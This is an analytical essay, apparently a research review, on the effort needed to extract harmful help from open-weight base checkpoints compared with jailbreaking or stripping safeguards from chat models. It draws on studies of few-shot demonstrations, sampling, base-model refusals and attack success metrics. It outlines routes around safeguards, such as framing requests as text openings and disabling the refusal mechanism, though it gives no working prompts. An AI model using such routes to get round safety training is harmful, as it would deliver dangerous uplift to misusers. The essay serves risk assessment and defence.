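# How much effort it takes to get harmful help from released base model weights

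## Base checkpoints, chat models and what counts as attacker effort

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, called weights, which its developer sets in stages. In the longest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, and the saved copy of its weights is a base checkpoint. Most people use only chat models, the assistants that developers make by training base models further to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud.

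Some developers publish weights for anyone to download, run and alter, and the makers of the Llama and Mistral families have published both base checkpoints and chat models. A base checkpoint looks hazardous because it has had no refusal training, but it is also awkward to use because it has had no instruction training. One argument for release is that a base checkpoint adds little danger, since it is awkward to use and a chat model's refusals are easy to get around. Whether that is right depends on how much effort a person would need to get harmful help from a base checkpoint compared with a chat model.

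### Why a base model continues text instead of answering

In January 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model further trained to follow instructions. OpenAI explained in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to do the task a user has in mind. It illustrated the difference with a harmless request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. In the published sample, GPT-3 gave no explanation and instead produced similar requests about the theory of gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution. InstructGPT's response to the same prompt began with people going to the Moon and taking pictures. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text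 on a random webpage."

GPT-3's output is quite reasonable as a guess at how a web page would continue. A line that reads like a classroom exercise often appears among other exercises, and Han (2023) made the same point in *In-Context Alignment* about pages that list related questions without answers. The sample shows two typical failures, since the model invents further questions and drifts from the Moon to evolution. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) add in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that a base model may also repeat the question, surround it with more context, or answer it incoherently. Given the Moon-landing request, it could print the same line again or describe the lesson in which a teacher sets it.

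None of this is refusal. The information may well be in the weights, and a different opening may bring it out.

### What instruction and refusal training add

To make InstructGPT, OpenAI paid people to write examples of good answers and to rank the model's outputs. It trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce outputs that the second model scored highly. This took less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, so OpenAI described the procedure as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompts alone. The training made the model much more convenient to use, and OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

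Lin and colleagues looked at the same change token by token. They took a Llama 2 chat model's answers to 1,000 questions and checked which token the matching base model ranked highest at each position, given the same preceding text. The two models agreed on the top choice 77.7% of the time, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. The disagreements clustered near the start of answers and in words of style, caution and refusal, such as "However" and "cannot". Because the base model had the chat model's preceding words at every position, the comparison tests whether a base model can continue an answer that something else has begun, not whether it would begin one itself.

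That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a prompt can supply the beginning. Lin and colleagues put a general instruction and three demonstrations (worked question-and-answer examples for the model to imitate) in front of each question, and reported that strong base models then matched or beat their chat versions on a test of their own design. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) later tried the same demonstrations on several base models, including GPT-4's, and found that they still lagged behind instruction-trained models on an established benchmark. *RIDE* (2025) used more carefully chosen demonstrations and put a base Mistral model ahead of its instruction-trained version on three datasets. These tests mostly used general, harmless questions, and the results seem to depend on the benchmark. A few demonstrations seem to close much of the gap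 in usability, but it is unsettled whether they close all of it.

OpenAI noted in 2022 that a model that follows instructions better may also be easier to misuse, so developers must teach it to refuse some instructions. Instruction training reduces the effort needed to get help with any request, including harmful ones, and refusal training then increases the effort for harmful requests. An attacker would want a helpful-only model, which follows instructions and refuses nothing, but base checkpoints and chat models both need modification to become one.

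The difference between base and chat models has also become less clear since GPT-3. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cautions that we cannot rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' outputs. If they were, they may have learned to answer requests, and perhaps to refuse them, before any instruction training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) deliberately mixed pairs of harmful requests and refusals into the pretraining data of small models. A recent base checkpoint could therefore be easier to use than GPT-3 was, but also somewhat more likely to refuse.

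### The routes to a harmful answer

Someone who wants harmful help from a language model has at least five ways to go about it:

- Prompt a base model, framing the text so that the wanted answer is its likeliest continuation, usually with demonstrations.
- Sample a base model many times on the same prompt and keep the best result.
- Train a base model lightly on examples of instructions and answers, which yields something close to a helpful-only model.
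- Jailbreak a chat model, that is, find an input that gets it to answer what its developer trained it to refuse, leaving the weights alone.
- Remove a chat model's safeguards by changing its weights so that it no longer refuses.

Jailbreaking is the only one of these that works on a model behind a company's website without access to its weights or training. The company can filter traffic to that model, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do this for open weights that people run themselves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can trivially disable any filter outside the model and that developers can't recall the copies. They also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned to disable safeguards and then shared, so many attackers may only need to find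 and download a suitable one.

Researchers tend to test base and chat models in ways that measure different things, which makes the results harder to compare. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines a jailbreak evaluation as a measure of how much a system's safety behaviour worsens when a tester disguises a harmful request that the system has already received in plain form. A base checkpoint with no trained refusals has little safety behaviour to worsen. Sam and colleagues instead give their base models the opening of a harmful text and check whether the models complete it.

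### The parts of attacker effort

Attacker effort has five parts here: skill, working time, samples (the number of outputs the attacker generates), compute and money. Computer security specialists have long divided effort in this way. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM*, a supplement to a standard handbook for security evaluators, lists elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. Knowledge of the target and window of opportunity hardly limit an attacker who has downloaded a set of weights, since they have the whole target and no deadline. Equipment is too broad a category for language models, because generating a thousand answers and running a training job both use a graphics processor but require very different skills.

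Recent proposals for measuring effort mostly measure only one part of it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses the dollars an attacker would expect to spend. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) uses compute, counted as the arithmetic operations an attack needs to reach a given success rate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) plots the hours each hired tester spends against the number of harmful requests they get answered, then adjusts the curves for obstacles such as account bans.

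The choice of what to count as effort matters because an attack can require little of one kind and a lot of another. Casper and colleagues observe that even where a model resists thousands of steps of adversarial training, carrying out those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that it is unclear how far the need to obtain suitable training data holds attackers back. Such an attack uses very little compute, but if assembling the data took a specialist a month, most people could not carry it out. A measure based only on compute would not include that work.

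Attacker effort can be fixed, meaning it is spent once to prepare a model or a method, or per-use, meaning it is spent again for every answer. Smartcard evaluators make nearly the same distinction. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), they score identifying an attack and later exploiting it separately, then add the points, partly because an attack gets much easier to repeat after someone has published a script for it. In the rating scales in GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), more than four months of work earns 6 points in identification and 10 in exploitation, so time needed for every repetition counts for more.

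If a method takes F hours to set up and v hours per answer, n answers take F + nv hours. As an invented example, suppose light training takes 40 hours to set up and then five minutes per answer, while coaxing a base model without that training takes no setup and an hour per answer. Coaxing takes less time up to about 43 answers, and training takes less time beyond that. So a person with a single question and a person running a long project should choose different methods, even if they are equally skilled.

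| Route | Fixed cost | Per-use cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a base model | A prompt and demonstrations that work | A few samples, and time to read them |
| Sampling a base model many times | Little beyond a working prompt | Many samples, and the skill to sort them |
| Training a base model lightly | Data, compute and some engineering skill | About that of ordinary chat |
| Jailbreaking a chat model | Finding an input that works | Low, until a host blocks the input or the account |
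| Removing a chat model's safeguards | Data or a known method, plus compute; almost nothing if someone has shared the result | About that of ordinary chat |

The dollar figure in *AI Security Leaderboard* is a fixed cost in this sense. It covers the search for a "universal" jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a post by the research organisation FAR.AI, defines this as a jailbreak that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models. Most of the difficulty is in establishing that an input works consistently, which is expensive, whereas finding one that works once is easy. Someone who has found a reliable input can share it, and the next user avoids that expense.

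### What a compliance rate leaves out

Studies of harmful help usually report a compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a grader judges the model to have answered. The jailbreak literature calls this the attack success rate. Many studies count a request as answered if any one of several attempts passes, so the rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if p is 1%, 90 attempts bring the chance to about 60%. At 392 attempts it is 98%.

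The figure of 392 comes from a well-known study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the 89% allowed the best of 392 responses per request, while the 31% allowed only one. They also took 160 requests from another study and sampled a Llama 2 chat model 50 times on each, with no jailbreak. At least one response passed for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that the other study had reported for its best jailbreak. (The two studies used different graders, and many of the 160 requests were not really harmful, so the 83% is weak evidence of danger.) Nguyen and colleagues found a similar jump with 50 requests to a Llama 2 chat model. None succeeded with one response per request and half succeeded with 100, according to their stricter grader.

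A compliance rate doesn't show how much effort was needed unless the number of attempts is also stated. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) criticizes such rates for counting a success the same whether it took one query or the whole budget. It proposes discounting each success by the number of steps it took.

The formula also leaves out the effort of finding the good answer among the samples. At a 1% success rate, an attacker needs 100 samples on average for each good answer, and someone has to recognise it. In an experiment, a grader does this automatically. A novice who cannot tell a sound answer from one that only seems plausible, and so picks blindly, has a 1% chance of choosing a good one however many samples there are. Extra samples therefore help people who already know something about the subject most, and those people probably need the model least.

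A model can also comply without giving useful help. When Nguyen and colleagues graded their 100-sample test by checking only for refusal phrases, every request counted as a success. The success rate was half under the stricter grader and about 42% in an informal reading by hand. In another of their tests, attacks that translated requests into less common languages scored 96.0% when graded by refusal phrases and 2.7% under the stricter grader. For one model, 31 of the 50 selected responses just translated the request back into English.

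This problem ought to be worse for base models. GPT-3's list of exercises about gravity and evolution contains no refusal phrase, so a phrase check would count it as a full answer about the Moon landing. Even a better grader may err more often on one kind of model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two systems both truly comply half the time, but a grader that is 80% accurate on each reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. This seems especially likely to happen when comparing rambling base-model text with tidy chat-model text.

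A sensible minimum is to grade compliance and helpfulness separately, as Sam and colleagues do for harmless requests by splitting "compliant and helpful" from "compliant but unhelpful". But a grader that rewards specific and convincing text will still pass a wrong answer if it has those qualities. Ideally, evaluations would measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it, but only trials with people can do so directly.

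### Which attacker

The route that takes the least effort may well be different for a novice with a laptop and a single question than for a funded team with machine-learning engineers and months to spend. Testing can show which route is easiest for each, but developers have to judge which of them to consider when deciding whether to publish a base checkpoint. In a realistic-attacker measurement, testers use only the skill, time and money that likely misusers have. In a worst-case measurement, they look for the most harmful help that a capable, well-funded actor could get from the weights. The same checkpoint could pass the realistic test and fail the worst-case one, so a claim that its release adds little marginal risk (risk beyond what existing models and other sources already allow) is incomplete without a description of the attacker.

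## Experiments that prompt base models for harmful help

Researchers were prompting base models for harmful text before there were chat models to jailbreak. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a base model, through an API that let customers send text to the model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI gave academic access to a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies that researches terrorism and extremism. Two of the centre's researchers, McGuffie and Newhouse, reported in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) that getting GPT-3 to produce extremist propaganda took very little work.

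### From fine-tuning GPT-2 to prompting GPT-3

The centre had run a similar test in 2019 on GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor. To get convincing manifestos from GPT-2, the researchers had to collect many real ones and fine-tune the model (train it further) on them. They used a modest rented computer, to match what a group without a state sponsor could afford, and the training took 10 to 12 hours. The resulting model wrote everything in the style of a manifesto, and the researchers could not easily switch a model trained on one ideology to another.

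McGuffie and Newhouse got GPT-3 to produce the kinds of text they wanted, including forum threads and manifestos, by putting a few short examples in the prompt, with no extra training. GPT-3 answered questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory neutrally and, in their judgement, correctly when given no examples, but answered the same questions as a believer would after three slanted examples. The outputs they printed came from the first or second attempt at each prompt.

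GPT-2 had to be trained again for each new ideology. The 2019 work covered four, which would have taken about 40 to 48 hours of computing in total if each took the same time to train. With GPT-3, the upfront work was choosing some examples.

Some of that saving comes from the switch from GPT-2 to the far more capable GPT-3 rather than from prompting, and the report doesn't separate the two effects. The 10 to 12 hours are computer time, which needs almost no human attention. Neither side of the comparison includes the hours spent selecting texts, a task done by specialists who already knew what authentic extremist writing looks like.

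The task also suited a base model unusually well, because a forum post only has to sound authentic, and pretraining more or less teaches a model to imitate style. Technical instructions also have to be correct, and a model can imitate how they look while getting the substance wrong. Even for propaganda, McGuffie and Newhouse judged the text themselves and recommended a later survey to test whether readers would believe it.

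They also used a model that someone else ran. They noted that hosting a model like GPT-3 still took "enterprise-scale resources", so their concern was an unregulated copy. Downloadable base checkpoints have since provided something like that, and many are small enough to run on much cheaper hardware.

### Prompting compared with malicious fine-tuning

Four years later, *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made the most direct comparison of a prompted base model with another route. It tested the belief that base models are protected against misuse because they follow instructions poorly. The researchers collected 240 harmful requests, 30 in each of eight categories that OpenAI prohibits, such as fraud, malware and physical harm. They gave these requests to five base models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion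 parameters, and 7-billion-parameter models from the Baichuan and InternLM families. These models are now old; Llama 2 dates from 2023.

Each base model received the requests in four ways:

- as a bare question;
- after the general-purpose demonstrations that Lin and colleagues had written for harmless use;
- after three ordinary question-and-answer pairs from the researchers' own dataset, with answers by an older OpenAI model;
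- after demonstrations that the researchers had written by hand for this purpose.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the chat version of each model on harmful examples so that it would stop refusing, then asked it the bare questions. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on relevance (how well the answer does what the user asked), clarity, factuality, depth (how much evidence it gives) and technical detail. The researchers call the average of these five scores the risk level.

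| Method | 7B average | 7B relevance | 70B average | 70B relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, bare question | 3.05 | 3.93 | 3.13 | 3.55 |
| Base model, general-purpose demonstrations | 3.61 | 2.52 | 3.29 | 1.22 |
| Base model, ordinary demonstrations | 3.75 | 4.57 | 3.71 | 4.72 |
| Maliciously fine-tuned chat model, bare question | 3.93 | 3.92 | 3.70 | 3.14 |
| Base model, researchers' own demonstrations | 4.30 | 4.44 | 4.20 | 4.22 |

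The table gives the scores for the smallest and largest Llama 2 models. The researchers' own demonstrations had the highest average score on all five models, from 3.80 for Baichuan to 4.30 for the smallest Llama 2. On this measure, a prompted base model was at least as dangerous as a chat model deliberately trained to remove its safeguards.

However, the average is a poor measure of danger. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 3.29 with the general-purpose demonstrations, higher than the 3.13 it averaged with a bare question. With the demonstrations, it scored 4.99 for both clarity and factuality but only 1.22 for relevance, where a score of 1 means that the answer is off topic or a refusal. The model was most likely imitating a polite, responsible assistant and declining in clear, accurate sentences. A user with harmful aims would have got almost nothing from these answers, despite their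 higher average.

On relevance, however, the ordinary demonstrations scored higher than the researchers' own on all five models. On the three Llama 2 models, even the base model given only the question scored at least as high as the fine-tuned chat model, though the fine-tuned model was clearly ahead on the other two. Getting these base models to attempt an answer therefore seems to have taken little effort. The researchers' own demonstrations mostly added substance. For the smallest Llama 2, they raised the depth score from 2.78 to 3.93 and the detail score from 2.55 to 3.52, compared with ordinary demonstrations.

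It is less clear whether the content of the answers was good. With the researchers' own demonstrations, the three Llama 2 models scored almost the same (4.30, 4.15 and 4.20), although the largest has ten times as many parameters as the smallest and should make fewer errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the demonstrations matters more than the size of the model. GPT-4 may instead have scored the answers on their form, which demonstrations can teach, and missed errors that a larger model would avoid. To check the grader, the researchers revised their scoring instructions until people approved of 87.5% of GPT-4's explanations, but this doesn't establish that the models' answers would work in practice.

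The comparison with fine-tuning is also slightly uneven, because the fine-tuned chat model received only the question, while the base model also received worked examples of good answers. Such examples might have improved the fine-tuned model's answers too. The results show that prompting a base model can compete with a basic version of safeguard removal, but not that it beats the best version.

### The claim that almost anyone could do it

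Wang and colleagues say that exploiting this weakness requires no specialised knowledge or training and that "almost anyone" could do it. They say jailbreaking and malicious fine-tuning, by contrast, often take substantial human effort, expertise or hardware. If they are right, prompting a base model is the easiest of the three ways to get harmful help, and releasing base weights is riskier than it seems from how awkward the models are to use.

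The experiment's scores compare the quality of the answers and don't measure the effort of getting them. Researchers in the field wrote the demonstrations, following design rules they had drawn from earlier research, and the paper doesn't report how long this took. Nobody without their background tried to do the same. The researchers also didn't jailbreak a chat model, so their claim that jailbreaking is harder is based on their description of other people's work.

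Tests in which the researchers altered their demonstrations give some indirect evidence about how much skill is needed. With simpler demonstrations, the average score fell from 4.30 to 3.75 for the smallest Llama 2 and from 4.15 to 3.67 for the 13-billion-parameter version, putting both below the matching fine-tuned chat models (3.93 and 3.75). Relevance hardly changed. A person with no particular skill could therefore probably have got these models to respond, but might have received less substantial answers than a fine-tuned chat model gives.

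The claim could still be true in one sense, because once somebody has written good demonstrations, other people can reuse the same text on new requests. The researchers' demonstrations worked on five models and across all eight categories, and the smallest Llama 2 averaged above 3.9 in each category. The two smaller Llama 2 models also averaged above 3 in English, Chinese, German and French. A novice who obtained finished demonstrations would only need to add a question and run the model. But a finished jailbreak or a chat model that someone has already stripped of its safeguards is just as easy to reuse, so this doesn't show that it's easier to get harmful help from base models.

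### Base models that refuse

Wang and colleagues assumed that base models rarely refuse, since nobody has trained them to. Later that year Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that some refuse often. They gave 100 harmful requests to each of three base models, Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and the original LLaMA (7 billion), and counted the answers that began with a typical refusal phrase. On average the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both kinds refused only about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were reacting to the harm rather than failing at random.

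The researchers formatted each request as a message to an assistant, so a refusal is a likely continuation if assistants in the model's training data refuse such requests. Chatbot output in the pretraining data is one likely source of these refusals. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were both trained after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and many of their refusals read much like a chat model's.

Chatbot text can't fully explain the refusals, because the original LLaMA refused about half of the requests even though its web data predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, and when the researchers altered its internal activity to make it refuse more, it often responded that it didn't understand or couldn't help. It also sometimes repeated the request, so some of its refusals may reflect limited ability more than caution. The post also credits *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a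 Few Tokens Deep* (2024) with earlier evidence that the base versions of Llama 2 and the first Gemma refuse.

Commenters on the post suggested that developers had deliberately shaped the pretraining data. Google's report on Gemma 2 describes filtering out unsafe text, and the report on Qwen 2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes adding instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. If this is common, some base checkpoints come with a partial safeguard.

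It is unclear how much effort that safeguard adds. Kissane and colleagues warn that small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output a lot, and they advise against putting much weight on the exact rates. A comment under the post reports that Pythia, an older base model trained on a public collection of text, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain layout and 100% with the same weights when the text opened by describing a helpful and polite assistant. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was also sensitive to the prompt, but in the other direction. Its relevance score rose from 1.22 with one set of demonstrations to 4.72 with another.

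Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests however they are phrased, though this doesn't always work. A base model's refusals seem to depend much more than a chat model's on whether the prompt makes an assistant's reply a likely continuation, which the person writing the prompt controls. Kissane and colleagues also found that refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models rely on the same internal mechanism as in the chat versions, and that disabling it nearly eliminated them. An attacker who can remove a chat model's refusals could probably remove a base model's too.

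### Compliance rates of newer base models

In more recent tests, unmodified base models vary widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (July 2026), Peng, Rong and colleagues put 200 harmful requests directly to three base models and their chat versions, with no jailbreak. The Qwen3.5 base model refused 97.5% of the requests, the Llama 3.1 base model 47.5%, and the Ministral 3 base model 29.5%.

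Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested two Llama base models while developing a tool that detects whether someone has altered a model's safety training. He reports compliance rates of 0.75 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. Each rate comes from 20 requests, so the 95% Wilson confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.53 to 0.89 for the first model and 0.67 to 0.96 for the second. The intervals are approximate because 0.88 does not correspond to a whole number of requests out of 20, which suggests that he counted partial answers as half.

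The next table puts the results on a common scale by converting refusal rates to the share of requests each model did not refuse.

| Model | Test | Base version: not refused | Chat version: not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three older models | Kissane and colleagues | 52% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | Peng and colleagues | 2.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Peng and colleagues | 52.5% | 4% |
| Ministral 3, 8B | Peng and colleagues | 70.5% | 14.5% |
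| Llama 3.1, 8B | Messenger | 75% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Messenger | 88% | 30% |

Both tests included Llama 3.1, so their results can be roughly compared. The base version's rates of 52.5% and 75% might differ only by chance, because Messenger used few requests, but the gap between the chat version's rates of 4% and 57% is too large for that. The two tests used different requests, and some of Messenger's may have been milder. His grader also searched only for refusal phrases, in the first 250 characters of each answer. He reports that spot checks confirmed its accuracy, but irrelevant answers can still pass a search for refusal phrases, so his rates are best read as upper limits on useful help.

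*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) avoids this problem by separately measuring how often a model doesn't refuse and how often its answer contains content that fulfills the harmful request. None of the rates in the table make that distinction. They show only how often models refused. The share of useful answers must be lower than the share of requests that models didn't refuse, but these tests don't show by how much.

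In the completion test, Sam and colleagues give their base models the beginnings of texts instead of requests. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) created the test in *Safety Pretraining* by rewriting existing sets of harmful requests as text openings. In their results, an ordinary base model with 1.7 billion parameters completed these harmfully 44% of the time. A model of the same size, trained on data that included refusals and explanations of why harmful material is harmful, did so 11% of the time.

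Sam and colleagues used the test to find out when in pretraining such data works best. Among their base models, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe, completing more harmful openings than those that had seen harmful topics with explanations and refusals. However, the test measures whether a model goes along with a harmful opening, not whether it has dangerous knowledge. A model that has seen little harmful text may never have learned to steer away from it, and could still be less useful to someone who wants accurate instructions. A high rate on this test is therefore weak evidence that a checkpoint would give much uplift.

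Harmful completions also seem easy to get in bulk. To collect examples of unsafe answers for its evaluation, *Beyond Safe Data* turned requests into openings and had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 base model continue them. The paper describes this as a deliberate way around the model's safeguards. But the text only had to be recognisably unsafe, which is a lower standard than instructions that work.

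No published test of a 2025 or 2026 base checkpoint seems to report attacker effort in full. The closest measure is computer time. Messenger says his 20 requests took two to three minutes per model on a single data-centre graphics processor, or six to nine seconds for each answer of up to 256 tokens. He also lists high-end consumer graphics cards as sufficient to run his scanning tool on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so an attacker would not need a data centre for a model of that size. Compute is evidently a very small part of the effort of prompting these checkpoints. The larger part is probably the time and knowledge a person needs to write a working prompt and recognise a correct answer, which the tests did not measure.

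## What extra sampling and light training add to base models

Someone who prompts a base model and gets a poor answer can sample again or train the model to answer better. Which takes less effort depends mainly on the share of usable samples.

### How many samples a usable answer takes

If each sample is usable with probability p, independently of the others, an attacker needs an average of E = 1/p samples to get a usable one. This follows from E = 1 + (1 − p)E, since the attacker always draws one sample and has to start again with probability 1 − p. An unlucky attacker will need more. To have a probability q of getting at least one usable sample, the attacker needs n = ln(1 − q)/ln(1 − p) samples, rounded up, which comes from solving the earlier formula 1 − (1 − p)^n = q.

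If 5% of samples are usable, it takes 20 samples on average to get a usable one, and 59 to have a 95% chance of getting at least one. If half are usable, the figures are 2 and 5.

At the speed Messenger reported, one graphics processor would generate 59 short answers in under nine minutes. If a person needs ten minutes to check each answer, checking all 59 takes almost ten hours. Ten minutes is an invented figure, but checking would take longer than generating unless the real figure were about 60 times smaller. Renting a graphics processor also costs only a few dollars an hour, much less than paying someone who knows the subject.

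| Usable share | Average samples | Samples for a 95% chance | Average checking time | Chance of ten correct steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 59 | 3 h 20 min | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 20 min | 1 in 1,024 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 2 | 11 min | 35% |

The table assumes that the checker never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that it accepts 90% of usable answers and 10% of unusable ones. When half of all samples are usable, 90% of the accepted answers are usable. When only 5% of samples are usable, that share falls to about a third, because the checker sees many more unusable answers. A moderately competent checker could therefore work much less well with a poor model than with a good one.

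Raising the usable share from 5% to 50% saves three hours of checking per usable answer. If light training had that effect and took 40 hours to set up, as in the earlier invented example, it would save more time than it took to set up by the 14th usable answer. A better prompt might achieve the same increase sooner.

An average p can also be misleading. If 10% of samples are usable on half of an attacker's questions and none are usable on the other half, the average is 5%, but no amount of sampling will produce a usable answer to any question in that half.

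### Tasks with many steps

Many harmful projects would need a series of correct steps, and errors compound. If each of ten steps is done correctly with probability s, and any mistake ruins the result, a single run succeeds with probability s^10. That is 60% for s = 95%, 35% for s = 90% and 11% for s = 80%.

At s = 50%, an attacker who can judge only the finished result needs 1,024 complete runs on average. An attacker who can check each step before starting the next needs about two samples per step, or 20 in all, and a little over three hours of checking. With step-by-step checking, the effort grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially. But it requires someone who can recognise a correct intermediate step, and in some tasks a mistake doesn't show until the end.

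The formula underestimates how often models succeed when they can notice and repair their own mistakes, a skill that later training seems to improve. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models on long interactive tasks before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. Given identical situations, the trained model chose the better next step only 46.8% of the time in a programming task and 42.8% in a simple navigation game. But after the researchers inserted a wrong step, it completed the programming task 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the untrained model, and the game 51.3% of the time, against 38.6%.

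"Untrained" here means the model before this round of training, which is not necessarily a base checkpoint. Still, the result suggests that tests of single answers will overstate how capable base models are. A base checkpoint could match a trained model on individual steps and still do much worse on a ten-step task.

### What many samples reveal on harmless problems

Mathematics gives the best evidence of how much more a base model can do than its typical answer shows, because software can check thousands of samples against known answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used math problems to test whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning ability or makes them use existing ability more reliably. It compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using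 pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct.

With one sample per problem, the trained models were ahead, in one comparison by nearly 30%. As the number of samples rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 samples per problem. The researchers gave the base models no demonstrations. Many of the base models' answers were badly formatted or nonsensical, but with enough samples some were well formed and correct. The researchers found the same pattern in programming and in problems with images, though most of the starting models in those tests were already instruction-trained.

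A model can reach a correct number by bad reasoning, and drawing more samples makes a lucky guess more likely. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sample with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems in one set and 5 of 6 in a harder one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used another language model to grade the reasoning on a larger scale. When only samples with both a correct answer and correct reasoning counted, the trained model outscored the base model at every number of samples tested, up to 1,024.

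The hand check covered few problems, and an automatic grader of reasoning makes mistakes, so neither result is conclusive. Wen and colleagues' stricter count is probably more relevant to misuse, because someone who wants instructions needs the steps to be right, not just the final answer.

Base models also need many samples to catch up with trained ones. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and a version they had trained with reinforcement learning. With 16 samples per problem, the base model solved 30% of a set of competition problems and the trained model solved 40%. On easier problems, the figures were 83% and 95%.

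### The missing answer key

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k samples matches the answer key. Yue and colleagues use it to find the limits of a model's ability, not to assess practical utility. They note that practical methods of choosing among samples may miss the correct one.

An attacker has to use one of those practical methods, because someone who already had the answer key would not need the model. Checking 128 samples at ten minutes each would take someone who knows the subject about 21 hours. Taking the most common answer avoids the checking, but *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out that repeated samples can agree on a wrong answer. This method is also hard to apply to long instructions, since no two samples will be the same.

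Software is the main exception because programs can be tested automatically, as Yue and colleagues did for their programming problems. Where an attacker can test the output easily and safely on a computer, checking may take seconds instead of ten minutes, and it may be enough for 1% or less of the output to be usable. Large-scale sampling should therefore add more to the risk from harmful code than to the risk from physical procedures, which have to be carried out to be tested.

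### Better answers without an answer key

Some methods improve a base model's answers without anyone grading them. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed power sampling, which favours complete answers that have a high probability under the model. It raises each answer's probability to a power, usually 4, and samples in proportion to the result. With a power of 4, an answer that was 1.6 times as likely as another becomes about 6.6 times as likely.

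Nobody can calculate this for every possible answer, so the method approximates it. It generates a block of text, picks a random point in the text so far, and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps either the old or the new version, usually the one with the higher probability under the model, and repeats this ten times before moving on to the next block. On the researchers' main set of maths problems, this generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Two faster versions appeared in early 2026. *Scalable Power Sampling* takes about 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary sampling, and *Power-SMC* reports running 7 to 40 times faster than the original method.

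In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) questioned whether such an elaborate method is necessary and tried two simpler ones. The first is lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours more likely tokens, which needs almost no extra computation. The second, best-of-N, generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest average probability per token. Both studies tested the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 on maths problems and graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

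| Method | Maths, Karan and Du | Maths, Talwar and colleagues | Science, Karan and Du | Science, Talwar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 39.0% | 27.8% | 28.6% |
| Lower temperature | 62.8% | 63.1% | 30.3% | 31.4% |
| Best-of-N | not tested | 67.2% | not tested | 32.2% |
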